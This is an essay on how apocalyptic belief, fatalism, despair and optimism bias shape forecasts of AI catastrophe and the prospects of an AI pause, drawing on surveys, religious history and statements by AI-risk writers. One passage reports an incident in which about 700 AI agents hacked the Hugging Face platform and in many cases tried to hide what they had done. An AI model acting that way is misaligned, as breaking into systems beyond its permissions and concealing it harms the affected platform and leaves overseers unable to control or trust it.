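Accounts of the study differ slightly on the belief that humans are causing the end of the world. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*, links this belief only to seeing risks as more severe. *Apocalypse now?*, a statement from UC Irvine, Billet's university, reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it also supported more extreme action. In both accounts, people who expected a divine cause supported less extreme action.

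StudyFinds reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. If those figures cover only the five dimensions, they correspond to correlations of about 0.39 and 0.40 between people's actual answers and those predicted from their beliefs. That link is substantial for a survey, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The link persisted when the researchers controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism.

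People who welcome the end supported drastic measures to prevent it, which puzzled the researchers. Religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking did not explain this support. Some of these people may have liked the measures for other reasons, since a person who hopes for a new world may not mind overthrowing the present government.

The survey cannot show that apocalyptic beliefs cause any of these attitudes. Fear of nuclear war might lead someone to believe the world will end soon, or a deeper trait might produce both. The survey also provides little direct evidence about AI. Because it covered five kinds of risk, only about 280 people would have answered questions about technology, a category that combined AI with disinformation. They were members of the public, not AI experts, and a person might support a drastic measure without believing it would work.

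### Fatalism and its alternatives

Billet and colleagues found that people who thought the end of the world was close were more willing to support extreme action. This belief could instead have made them care less about the future and become fatalistic, believing that no available action would change the outcome.

*Enlightenment Now*, in a passage reprinted in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, cites a less encouraging 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks grim, so people must focus on looking after themselves and those they love. But someone can agree and still vote for a ban on superintelligence. In the University of Wollongong's *Many fear the worst for humanity, so how do we avoid surrendering*, researchers who ran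 a survey of this kind caution that people's answers probably express a general fear and loss of faith in the future more than a considered judgement of particular risks.

Religious history suggests that whether people believe they can affect events matters more than whether they expect an end. The sociologist James Hughes set this out in a chapter on millennialism, the expectation that a perfect world will replace the present one, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Christian premillennialists expect terrible times before Christ returns, and generally believe that people can affect neither the timing nor the outcome and can only save as many souls as possible first. Postmillennialists believe that people must achieve certain things before the perfect world can come, a doctrine that inspired campaigns against slavery and alcohol. Amillennialists think the new age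 has already begun, in the form of an institution such as the Church.

Hughes finds the same division among Marxists. In one version of the theory, capitalism will destroy itself whatever anyone does, and revolutionaries only explain this to the workers. Leninists shared this confidence about the outcome but thought a revolutionary party would have to bring it about.

The medieval historian Matthew Gabriele draws a similar contrast in Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*. He suggests that Calvinists, who believe in predestination, might conclude that they can do nothing about an approaching end. Catholic and Orthodox Christians have been freer to think that a good king or a reform movement could delay it. He offers this as a first thought and says much depends on the particular community.

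Applying these distinctions to AI is an inference, but it separates people who might otherwise seem to share an apocalyptic belief. Miotti expects a disaster that humans would cause and governments can still prevent. Barnett and colleagues also expect humans to transform the world, but they think nobody can prevent this permanently. Their forecast would presumably count as having a human cause on Billet's questionnaire, but it leaves people about as little say as a divine plan would. People who believe it might therefore share the reluctance to act that Billet and colleagues found among people who expected a divine cause. Nobody seems to have tested this.

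### Paradise and ruin

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the best-known comparison between AI and religious apocalypse. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought. Believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so they can live there.

Geraci found all three in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both men regard the human body as a frustrating home for a mind, because it learns slowly and then dies. They expect machines to create a new world of computation, which people will enter by uploading their minds. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that the order of events resembles that in the Book of Revelation, where Christ reigns on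 Earth for a thousand years before God replaces it with a new creation. In the AI version, technology produces a paradise on Earth before machine life replaces biological life.

Moravec even describes a counterpart to damnation. Hughes quotes his warning that an entity that can't keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and that humans who stay too long on Earth may meet this fate. Some people call the expected event the "Techno-rapture", after the Christian belief that God will lift the righteous out of the world and leave everyone else behind. Kurzweil joked about the resemblance by printing a picture of himself with a street prophet's sign. Hughes reports that most people who share Kurzweil's expectations angrily reject the comparison and say they are only extrapolating from scientific trends.

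People who expect ruin can tell almost the same story as optimists. In his 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology posed a new kind of danger because their products could copy themselves. He called for the world to give up these technologies voluntarily. Hughes observes that Joy and Kurzweil agreed about which technologies were coming and roughly when, and disagreed only about whether the result would be good. In 2005 Joy and Kurzweil jointly condemned the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they thought terrorists could use as a recipe. By the next year, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health had used the genome to develop a vaccine.

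An apocalyptic outlook therefore doesn't determine whether someone hopes for superintelligence or dreads it. Hughes lists four biases that can come with it: excessive optimism, excessive pessimism, fatalism and messianism, which is the conviction that a particular person, group or project has a unique role in saving the world. An AI company that thinks only its staff can build superintelligence safely might have the messianic bias, and so might a campaign group that thinks only its members understand the danger. Hughes adds that millennialists tend to divide everyone into friends and enemies, and can come to hate people with a slightly different version of the faith more than outright opponents.

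His chapter illustrates these biases with historical examples and doesn't measure how common they are. Some of the examples also have other explanations. For instance, the technology writer Kevin Kelly noticed that most people who predict electronic immortality expect it within their own lifetimes, and he suspected a bias towards optimism. This could well be wishful thinking, but people who expect AI to kill everyone also often give near dates, and they have no obvious reason to want it to happen soon.

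### The flying saucers that never came

People who compare a movement to a doomsday cult may also mean that its members would cling to their beliefs after a prediction failed. The most famous evidence that people do this is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Their team secretly joined the followers of Dorothy Martin, who predicted in 1954 that a great flood was coming and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. They wanted to test the idea that people with strong convictions respond to clear disproof by trying harder to convert others. They reported that Martin's followers did this when neither the flood nor the saucers arrived, and the book helped to establish the theory of cognitive dissonance.

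The University of Michigan unsealed Festinger's papers in early 2025. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly uses them to argue that Martin recanted, her group dissolved and its efforts to win converts ceased, which is nearly the reverse of the original account. Kelly also accuses the researchers of fabricating psychic messages and manipulating the group. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the events at the climax of the study. According to Bunk, the group called him "Brother Henry".

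Kelly's criticism is recent. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* concludes that he exposed many ethical breaches but has not persuaded everyone that the book's main argument fails (quoted in SocraticGadfly, 2025, *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?*). Even if the book were accurate, it would describe one small group that had psychologists among its members.

Some movements outlive a failed prophecy. Hughes mentions the Seventh-day Adventists and the Jehovah's Witnesses, who grew out of a nineteenth-century movement that calculated the date of Christ's return and have flourished despite failed predictions. But movements that collapsed after a failed date are much less likely to be famous today, so these examples don't show how often movements survive one.

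There is therefore little basis for predicting how people would react if their forecasts about AI failed. Someone who expected AGI or a treaty by a certain year might move the predicted date later. This can protect a belief, but an unbiased forecaster would also choose a later date after learning that progress was slower than expected.

### Can a true warning sound like a prophecy?

People who dismiss warnings about AI as apocalyptic usually reason that humans have always been fascinated by stories about the end of the world, and that every prediction of it so far has been wrong, so this one probably is too. The philosopher Neil Levy takes this argument seriously in *Dreaming of the End of the World*. He thinks people who enjoy such stories should worry about finding them more convincing than the evidence warrants.

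A calculation with invented figures shows how much this worry should matter. Suppose that if AI were about to cause a catastrophe, there would be a 90% chance of hearing prominent warnings. If people had little taste for stories about the end of the world, the chance of hearing the same warnings without any real danger might be 9%. The likelihood ratio would then be 10, and someone who had put the danger at 10% should raise their estimate to 53% on hearing the warnings. But if people love such stories, that chance might be 60%. The ratio would then be only 1.5, and the estimate should rise to 14%.

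The taste for apocalypse makes the warnings much weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't make them evidence of safety, so the estimate in this example never falls below the original 10%. It also doesn't weaken evidence that people can check for themselves, such as how an AI system behaves in a test.

The long record of failed prophecies is less reassuring than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Survivors will always find that every such prediction has failed so far, even if they are in real danger. The record does show that reading dates out of scripture is a bad way to forecast, which would count against predictions about AI if people had made them the same way.

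Geraci considered this difference in *Engineering Prophecies* (2018). He argued that the parallels with religion are a reason to doubt predictions of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He conceded that Moravec and Kurzweil at least had measurable trends to point to, but thought they extrapolated them too far, and wrote that Moravec's vision looked hardly any closer in 2018 than in the 1980s. Since 2018, AI has become far more capable, but nobody has uploaded a human mind. The religious parallel gave no way to tell which of their predictions would do better.

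Levy proposes judging whether people really believe what they report by looking at how they behave and what evidence they cite. In an Ipsos poll in May 2012, one in seven people around the world reported believing that the end was near, and 8% said it would come that December, when a Mayan calendar cycle ended. Few of them seem to have lost sleep over it or taken out large loans they never expected to repay. Levy concludes that most didn't really believe it and were enjoying a kind of make-believe. Some of the third of Americans in Billet's survey might have been doing the same.

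Climate scientists who predict catastrophe work to high standards of evidence because well-funded sceptics examine everything they publish. Some are anxious about the future or have decided not to have children. Levy infers that they sincerely believe their forecasts, and that these forecasts owe little to a fascination with the end of the world. He thinks it is probably too soon to say the same of experts who predict disaster from AI.

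Levy's test is better at detecting insincerity than error. A researcher who gives up a large salary to warn about AI shows that the fear is sincere, but so did the few nineteenth-century believers who reportedly abandoned their businesses to await Christ's return. Levy answers that only a tiny minority make such sacrifices without good evidence, so the sacrifices mean more when many experts make them. This is reasonable if the experts reached their views independently, but less convincing if they came from one community or chose their profession because they were already afraid.

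Hughes accepts that apocalyptic fears can be entirely justified, as was the fear of a civilisation-ending war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He also accepts that fatalism can be correct, because humanity could do nothing about a burst of gamma rays from colliding neutron stars. He treats a forecast's resemblance to millennialism as a reason to look for neglected evidence and alternative explanations, but doesn't think it settles whether the forecast is right.

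### Apocalyptic belief and the chances of a pause

A comet heading for Earth would fit the apocalyptic pattern very well, but whether engineers could deflect it would depend on its size and how much time they had. Similarly, the chances of an AI pause depend on governments, companies and chips, even if everyone discussing a pause sounds apocalyptic.

Hughes thinks that apocalyptic thinking biases judgements about what politics can achieve, and that all four biases lead people to underestimate collective action. Optimists think it is unnecessary, fatalists think it is useless, and messianists want support for their own mission more than for a policy. If he is right, people with an apocalyptic outlook will be too quick to call AI unstoppable, whether they expect it to bring paradise or ruin.

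This seems to conflict with Billet and colleagues' finding that people who think the end is near support extreme action. But Hughes also warns that people who find ordinary politics too slow may turn to authoritarian leaders or violence, and the extreme actions in the survey included martial law. A person could support martial law because they had lost hope in legislation. Campaigners for an AI pause now propose bills and treaties, which are ordinary politics, so this symptom doesn't fit them well.

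Apocalyptic fear can also help people prevent a disaster. In the late 1990s, some writers warned that old computer systems that stored years as two digits might fail when 1999 became 2000. Some Christians saw the problem as a sign of the end times, and some secular survivalists bought guns and generators. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and preparations, and very little went wrong when the date changed. Hughes says many analysts credit the preparations, though others still dispute whether all the work was necessary.

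The case shows that a problem can frighten the public and still be handled effectively, but it is a weak precedent for pausing AI. Every company had its own reason to repair its computers, whatever its competitors did. A pause would require companies to give up something profitable, and each would worry that others were carrying on. If a pause did prevent a disaster, people would probably have the same argument afterwards about whether it had been necessary.

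Noticing an apocalyptic pattern in an argument is most useful for finding the step that needs checking. Hughes observes that most believers in a coming Singularity describe technological progress as independent of human decisions. Kurzweil, for instance, insists that computing has advanced steadily through wars, plagues and depressions. Critics reply that he ignores other technologies whose progress stalled. But those events were also not attempts to stop computing, and wars often give governments a reason to invest in it. The trends he cites are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the major powers restricted advanced chips.

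Some arguments for a pause have an apocalyptic pattern too. Miotti wants governments to prohibit superintelligence "while we still can", which resembles a preacher's call to repent before it is too late. His deadline depends on how soon frontier AI development becomes too small for outsiders to monitor. Anyone can test this by tracking how much computing power developers need each year to reach a given level of ability, and how much of it inspectors could detect. His deadline is right if the amount falls as quickly as he expects, but governments have longer if developers keep needing enormous data centres.

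## Despair, optimism and personality

In *The benefits and risks of optimism (about AI safety)*, the novelist Karl von Wendt (2023) describes himself as a lifelong optimist. Publishers turned down his first three novels, so he wrote a fourth, which became a bestseller. Yet he thinks that racing to build AGI could destroy humanity's future. So an optimist can make a gloomy forecast about AI, and presumably some gloomy people expect it to turn out well.

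In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) distinguishes two senses of "optimist". In the first, an optimist expects better than the evidence justifies, so someone who gives a good outcome a 99% chance isn't an optimist if the evidence supports 99%. In the second, which Häggström is more willing to call rational, an optimist sees the future and its uncertainties accurately, and acts on the working assumption that what people do today may affect the outcome. Such a person could give an AI pause a 10% chance and still campaign for one. They couldn't act on the inevitability claim, though, because it implies that no one's choices matter.

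Mood can also change while a forecast stays much the same. In Menon and Zhang's experiment with 2,440 participants, people who read that human-level AI could come soon became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation. According to UC Merced, their views on when the job losses would occur did not meaningfully change.

### How despair could lead to "too late"

Repeated failure can teach people that effort is useless. In experiments in the 1960s, dogs that had received electric shocks they couldn't stop often didn't try to escape later shocks, even when they could. Psychologists call this learned helplessness. The "can't do attitude" that AI Impacts criticises in its essay on slowing down AI reminded one reader of it. Von Wendt reports something similar in himself. He had once been much more hopeful about persuading Germany to take the risk of extinction seriously, but by late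 2023 he found it "increasingly difficult to get up and even try".

Failure is also evidence, so it is reasonable to lose some hope after it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaigner thinks politicians are equally likely to be open or closed to persuasion. If they are open, each attempt has a 20% chance of working, and if they are closed, no attempt will work. After five failures, the campaigner should put the chance that politicians are open at 0.8⁵/(0.8⁵ + 1), or about 25%. A campaigner who now thinks persuasion is impossible has despaired too soon, and one who still puts the chance at 50% has ignored the failures.

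Despair can also come from all-or-nothing thinking. In AI Impacts' 2022 essay, Katja Grace suggests that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force greater than zero as unlimited. They count a delay as worthless if it can't last forever, and a regulation as worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects. They also assume that no finite penalty could matter against the economic incentives to build AI. Grace calls this a "weak guess" and says it may well be unfair.

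She argues that economic forces are often weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases show that valuable technologies can go undeveloped for a long time. They are weaker evidence about AI, because no company in the 1930s was spending billions to develop penicillin before its rivals.

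A partial restriction can matter even if one builder of superintelligence is enough to cause a disaster. If ten projects each had an independent 10% chance of building superintelligence in any given year, the chance that at least one succeeded in a year would be 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the average wait would be about a year and a half. If regulators shut down nine of them, the yearly chance would fall to 10% and the average wait would rise to ten years. The gain would be smaller if the surviving project hired the others' staff and bought their chips. People who favour a pause can make the opposite mistake by assuming that any treaty governments sign would stop AI completely.

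Believing that it is too late can also be a relief. People usually feel obliged to act only if they think there is a danger and that they could do something about it, so they can escape the obligation by denying either. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers admits that part of him had resisted thinking about the subject because he feared it would bring moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He wondered whether he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, having heard that everyone who read it became a vegetarian.

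Gowers, who has since joined the advisory panel of an institute that works on AI safety, was avoiding the question of danger. Someone who already accepts the danger could get the same relief by deciding that nothing can be done. Grace mentions the related discomfort of arguing for slower AI, which puts people in conflict with those building it. Some of the people she knew who worried about AI had friends in the industry, and they could avoid the conflict if they thought slowing AI was hopeless.

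### Climate fatalism

No experiment seems to have tested whether any of these routes to despair affects people's judgements about AI. The closest subject researchers have studied is fatalism about climate change, another danger that no single person or country can end. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* compares writers who say it is already too late to prevent a climate catastrophe, writers who think there is still time, and Brooks, whose position is in between. Brooks thinks a future environmental catastrophe is unavoidable and efforts to limit warming can achieve only so much, but that they still have some point.

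Such a middle position may be easier to hold about the climate than about AI. Preventing even a fraction of a degree of warming does some good, whereas nobody could adapt to a superintelligence that killed everyone. The nearest equivalent for AI is to value delay for its own sake, as the AI Futures Project does.

*A wise person plants a tree* reports that people interviewed in Poland grew more hopeless as they learned more about failed efforts to stop climate change. This could reflect learned helplessness, or reasonable conclusions drawn from bad news. The interviewees still kept finding reasons for hope, though they believed many of the consequences were inevitable. One 21-year-old woman said she hoped people could still stop the catastrophe, but was not optimistic if nothing changed.

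*Exploring Farmers' Climate Change Perceptions and Adaptation Intentions*, a study from Austria, gives some support to the idea that fatalism relieves people of responsibility. The researchers call one group of farmers climate change fatalists. These farmers felt very negative about climate change, although few of them had suffered much from it. They had no plans to adapt and expected the government and consumers to act instead. They either knew of no effective way to adapt or thought the usual measures useless or too expensive. But many of them also described their farms as small and unlikely to survive global competition. If that was true, their fatalism may have been an accurate view of how little they could do.

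In *Intersection Between Eco-Anxiety and Lexical Labels*, a study of Spanish-language digital media, researchers classed 29% of users' responses as catastrophic thinking or fatalism. Many of these responses came from young activists, which suggests that people can call collapse inevitable and still campaign against it. The figure doesn't measure how many people hold such views, because those who feel strongly probably post more.

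Evidence on whether distress makes people act is mixed. *Pro-Environmental Behavior and Climate Change Anxiety, Perception, Hope, and Despair* cites an American Psychological Association survey in which people with eco-anxiety were twice as likely as others to say they felt motivated to reduce their contribution to climate change. It also cites Clayton and Karazsia, who found no correlation between climate anxiety and behaviour. Both findings could be true, since people don't always do what they feel motivated to do.

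Campaigners may also hide their despair. *Prioritizing adaptation and mitigation in the climate movement* discusses work by Kleres and Wettergren, who argue that climate movements in the global North treat fear and hopelessness as unproductive and have unspoken rules that keep such feelings out of discussions of strategy. AI campaigns may have similar rules, though this is an inference. If they do, their members' public statements will sound more hopeful than the members are. Other researchers the paper discusses think accepting a loss can itself produce a kind of hope.

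All this research is about how people feel, what they say and whether they act. It doesn't show that despair makes forecasts less accurate. Testing that would require comparing the forecasts of hopeless and hopeful people with what later happened.

### Depressive realism

Some people would argue that gloom improves forecasts. This idea, known as depressive realism, comes from a 1979 study by the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson. College students pressed a button and then estimated how much control they had over whether a light came on. The Medical Republic's *Sorry, depression doesn’t mean you’re more realistic* reports that the depressed students judged their control more accurately, while the others overestimated it. Many people took this to mean that depression removes a comforting illusion.

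Dev, Moore and colleagues repeated the work with newer methods in *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022). They found no association between depressive symptoms and this kind of bias, according to the blog post *Sadder but Wiser?* (2022). Don Moore said that the idea appeals to many people but "the evidence just isn't there to sustain it".

The finding that depressed people judge their control over events more accurately failed to replicate, so an observer who thinks AI can't be stopped shouldn't treat their own low mood as a sign that they see clearly. Even if the finding had held up, an experiment about whether pressing a button controls a light would be poor evidence of how well people judge the prospects of a treaty. But the failed replication doesn't show that depressed people are too pessimistic either. Geoffrey Hinton's description of himself as "mildly depressed" is therefore little reason to trust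 his forecasts more or less.

### Yudkowsky's change of emphasis

Eliezer Yudkowsky seems at first to be the clearest case of despair in the AI debate. In April 2022 he published an essay announcing, partly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity", but its forecast was serious. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises the essay as arguing that humanity is very likely doomed because making AI safe is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. Under the proposed strategy, people should still try to increase humanity's log odds of survival, and should think of this as dying with dignity.

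On this scale, doubling the odds of survival counts as the same achievement wherever one starts. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance to 67%, a gain of 17 percentage points, but raises a 1% chance to only 1.98%, a gain of about 1 point. With 8 billion people alive, even the smaller gain amounts to about 78 million expected lives. Yudkowsky's scale lets someone who is nearly certain of failure feel that their work counts, so the essay was partly an attempt to keep a bleak forecast from making people feel helpless. It didn't entirely work for Yudkowsky himself, who wrote that he was now trying a little less hard than when he had thought the chance of survival was around 50%.

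*Don't die with dignity* accepted the forecast for the sake of argument but called the mood "demotivating and depressing". In card games, a losing player with few "outs", or cards that would still let them win, should assume that one of them will come and play accordingly. This can help because players know which cards remain. Yudkowsky's essay had warned against a similar habit, in which people assume something comforting because they think they are doomed without it. Someone who does this repeatedly, he argued, soon ends up planning for a world that doesn't exist. Campaigners for a pause would make this mistake if they assumed that China will agree, that inspectors will catch cheats and that voters will stay interested, each time because the plan fails otherwise.

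In 2022 Yudkowsky was no more hopeful that people would stop AI than that they would make it safe. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In a March 2023 article in *TIME*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. MIRI (2024) explained the change in a strategy update. It had become less hopeful about a technical solution, partly because GPT-4 and its predecessor were more capable than some of its staff had expected, and more hopeful about an international halt, because the public and policymakers took warnings about extinction more seriously than it had predicted. Yudkowsky's article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking attendees for their probability of doom.

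General gloom should lower both hopes together, but these moved in opposite directions as news came in. So Yudkowsky's temperament can't fully explain his verdict in either year. Other motives could still have contributed, since people who have given up on one plan have a reason to find promise in another. The evidence MIRI cited was also about public interest, which falls far short of a treaty. But MIRI's new hope was modest. It wrote of "a glimmer of hope" and said that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, though every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote, expecting more from research, and from influencing decision-makers at AI companies, than from major regulation in the next one to three years.

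### High estimates of danger

By late 2026, several prominent people thought the danger was high and were calling for a stop. Nate Soares wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. A month later he said in an interview that it was more than 50% likely that humanity doesn't have a decade left. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he has paid nothing into his pension for about ten years. Yet Soares also said, "I don't think it's inevitable", and added that he does everything he can to prevent it. He said that with unlimited money he would buy the supply chain for chips and stop selling them.

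Soares even took hope from an incident in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. He thought it publicly demonstrated parts of his argument without, as far as anyone knew, causing lasting harm. News that AI is dangerous can therefore make a person more hopeful that governments will stop it.

Irving's estimate of about 50% puts him in a similar position. He says that human actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and thinks AI development should be paused now. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called in November for a pause in algorithmic progress at the frontier. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

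A person can think AI is very dangerous and still have hope of stopping it, but some estimates limit how hopeful they can consistently be. Let *P* be the chance that somebody builds superintelligence in a given period, and *D* the chance that it kills everyone if they do. The overall risk is *P* × *D*. Since *D* cannot exceed 100%, *P* must be at least as large as the overall risk. Someone who puts the overall risk over the next ten years at 54% can therefore give at most a 46% chance that nobody builds superintelligence by then, for whatever reason. If they also think *D* is 90%, then *P* is 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that nobody builds it.

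Soares's estimate of more than 50% appears to be of the overall risk. If so, he thinks people can stop superintelligence but probably won't do so in time. Christiano's 50% is conditional on developers pressing ahead, and Soares's statement about what will happen if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI is also conditional, so neither implies anything about whether developers will go ahead. A survey that asked only for the overall risk would probably find that people with high estimates were less hopeful about a pause. Some of that correlation would arise whatever the respondents' temperaments, because a lower chance of a pause means a higher overall risk.

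### Optimism bias

Optimism bias is a tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence supports. In the best-known study of it, published in 1980, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked American college students to compare their own chances of experiencing various events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to have good experiences, such as owning a home, and less likely to have bad ones, such as a heart attack before 40. They couldn't all be right, because the students as a group could not have better chances than the average student.

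In 2011 Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that some of this apparent optimism is a statistical artefact. Suppose an illness will strike five students in a class of 100, and every student knows their own fate. The 95 who will stay healthy correctly say that their risk, 0%, is slightly below the class average of 5%. The other five correctly say that theirs, 100%, is far above it. In percentages, these differences cancel out. But researchers often use a scale that runs from −3, much less likely than average, to +3, much more likely. If the healthy students choose −1 and the other five choose +3, the highest answer available, the average is −0.8, which looks like optimism even though every student is right.

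The same arithmetic makes unbiased people look pessimistic about rare good events, because most people correctly expect not to experience them. Researchers can therefore separate optimism from the artefact by asking about both rare good events and rare bad ones.

In a study also published in 2011, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues asked participants to estimate their chances of suffering various misfortunes, showed them the average risk for people like them, and then asked them to estimate again. Participants changed their estimates more when the average risk was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher.

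Harris, Hahn and other critics replied in 2016 that this method can also find bias in people who have none. Suppose a non-smoker thinks the average risk of an illness is 25% and her own is 10%. If she then learns that the average is 20%, that is good news, and she should lower her estimate slightly. But because 20% is higher than her own 10%, the researchers would class it as bad news that she had ignored. Sharot and a colleague answered in 2017 that the uneven updating remained when they allowed for such problems. The dispute is mostly about how large the bias is and how to measure it. It concerns people's own lives, so it doesn't settle whether they are also too hopeful about what governments will do.

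If uneven updating extends to news about AI, which is an inference, it could greatly affect the beliefs of people who follow the subject daily. Suppose good and bad news about a treaty arrive in equal amounts, and each good item should double the odds of success while each bad one should halve them. An unbiased observer who starts at 50% ends at 50%. An observer who starts at the same point but gives bad news half its proper weight on the logarithmic scale multiplies the odds by √2 with every pair of items, reaching 67% after two pairs and 97% after ten. A pessimist who discounted good news in the same way would fall to 3% after ten pairs.

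### Two kinds of hope about AI

An optimist could be too hopeful about AI in two ways that lead to opposite policies. Häggström separates hope that researchers can solve the technical problem of making AI safe from hope that people can agree not to build AI that might wipe them out. Someone too hopeful about the technical problem may think no pause is necessary, while someone too hopeful about cooperation may expect governments to agree on a pause when they won't.

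Häggström cites *Situational Awareness* as an example of an uneven mixture of optimism and pessimism. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote the 2024 report and wanted the United States to race to AGI as fast as possible. He was optimistic that researchers could make AI safe, but thought the Chinese Communist Party would never hold back from a world-destroying project unless an obviously superior United States forced it to. Since 2023, Yudkowsky has held nearly the reverse view, with almost no hope of solving the technical problem and a little hope for agreement. A general tendency towards hope or gloom would not explain either man's combination of views.

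Häggström considers Aschenbrenner's mixture very dangerous. He thinks undue pessimism about cooperation does more harm than undue pessimism about technical work, because it can be self-fulfilling, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt. Researchers would probably keep working on AI safety even if its prospects looked grim, because the nature of intelligence is so interesting.

This makes it harder to decide what a pessimist should say in public. Häggström once thought that Yudkowsky should have been more guarded, because his despair might demoralise people working on AI safety. He changed his mind after seeing a chart by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, which showed how hard the problem might be, on a scale from trivial to impossible. If it is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, other people need to know, or they might trust an AI that looks safe only in the laboratory. People also need accurate forecasts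 about cooperation, so the same case for candour applies, but an honest pessimist who is wrong about cooperation can help to make the forecast come true.

Von Wendt defines optimism as giving good outcomes more weight than they deserve and bad ones less. He thinks it is useful when the possible loss is small and the possible gain large. He would have lost little if his fourth novel had failed, but optimism about whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat could kill him. He puts confidence in controlling superintelligence in the same category as the mushroom. By his rule, optimism about a campaign for a pause would be acceptable if failure wasted only the campaigners' time, but less so if people relied on the pause and neglected technical safety work.

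A commenter called titotal objected that people who expect doom are biased too, and that von Wendt was demanding caveats only from optimists. Von Wendt conceded that some of them are biased, possibly including himself, but argued that a bias towards caution does more good than harm when the stakes are so high. High stakes are a reason to act cautiously, but people can do that without distorting their forecasts. A homeowner can buy fire insurance while knowing that the house probably won't burn down. Someone who exaggerates the chance of disaster to be careful may also underestimate the chance of preventing it.

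### Personality and attitudes to AI

Studies of personality have mostly asked whether people like or fear AI. In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People who were more agreeable, less lonely and less neurotic (less prone to anxiety and other negative emotions) tended to have more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. So did people with more confidence in their social abilities and more familiarity with technology. These links may be real but weak, because in a sample of that size even a correlation of 0.1, which would account for just 1% of the differences between people, is statistically significant.

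Studies of students are less consistent. *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* links neuroticism to more negative attitudes, as in the American study, but it also links agreeableness to them. *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence* covers 253 Chinese medical students. More neurotic students had lower scores for negative attitudes (a correlation of −0.26), while more agreeable students had higher scores for both positive attitudes (0.19) and negative ones (0.33).

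The scoring may explain why the Chinese results look odd. Some AI questionnaires reverse-score their negative items, so a high score means a more forgiving view of AI's faults. If this one did, agreeable students were more favourable to AI on both measures and neurotic students were less forgiving, which would match the American results.

In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) asked 159 Americans about the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. They measured correlations, which range from −1 to 1.

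| Measure | Correlation with a favourable attitude to AI |
|---|---|
| Expecting good consequences from the singularity | 0.58 |
| Positive feelings about the singularity | 0.57 |
| Using AI more | 0.23 |
| Fear of the singularity | −0.30 |
| Expecting bad consequences from the singularity | −0.35 |

Some of these links are strong, but they concern feelings about AI rather than temperament. Someone may fear the singularity because they are timid by nature or because they have read a persuasive argument. The link between feeling good about superhuman AI and having a favourable attitude to AI is also unsurprising, since the two questions are so similar. Men reported slightly less fear and slightly more positive feelings than women. Political orientation did not correlate significantly with any of the main measures.

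Coelho and colleagues also built a statistical model in which positive feelings and fear shape what people expect of the singularity, which then shapes their attitude to AI. Fear had a positive total effect on attitudes in the model (0.32), although the simple correlation between the two was negative. This is probably because fear and positive feelings are so strongly correlated (−0.58) that their effects are hard to separate, so the result doesn't show that frightening people makes them like AI. The researchers also questioned each person only once, so the model cannot show whether feelings shaped expectations or the reverse.

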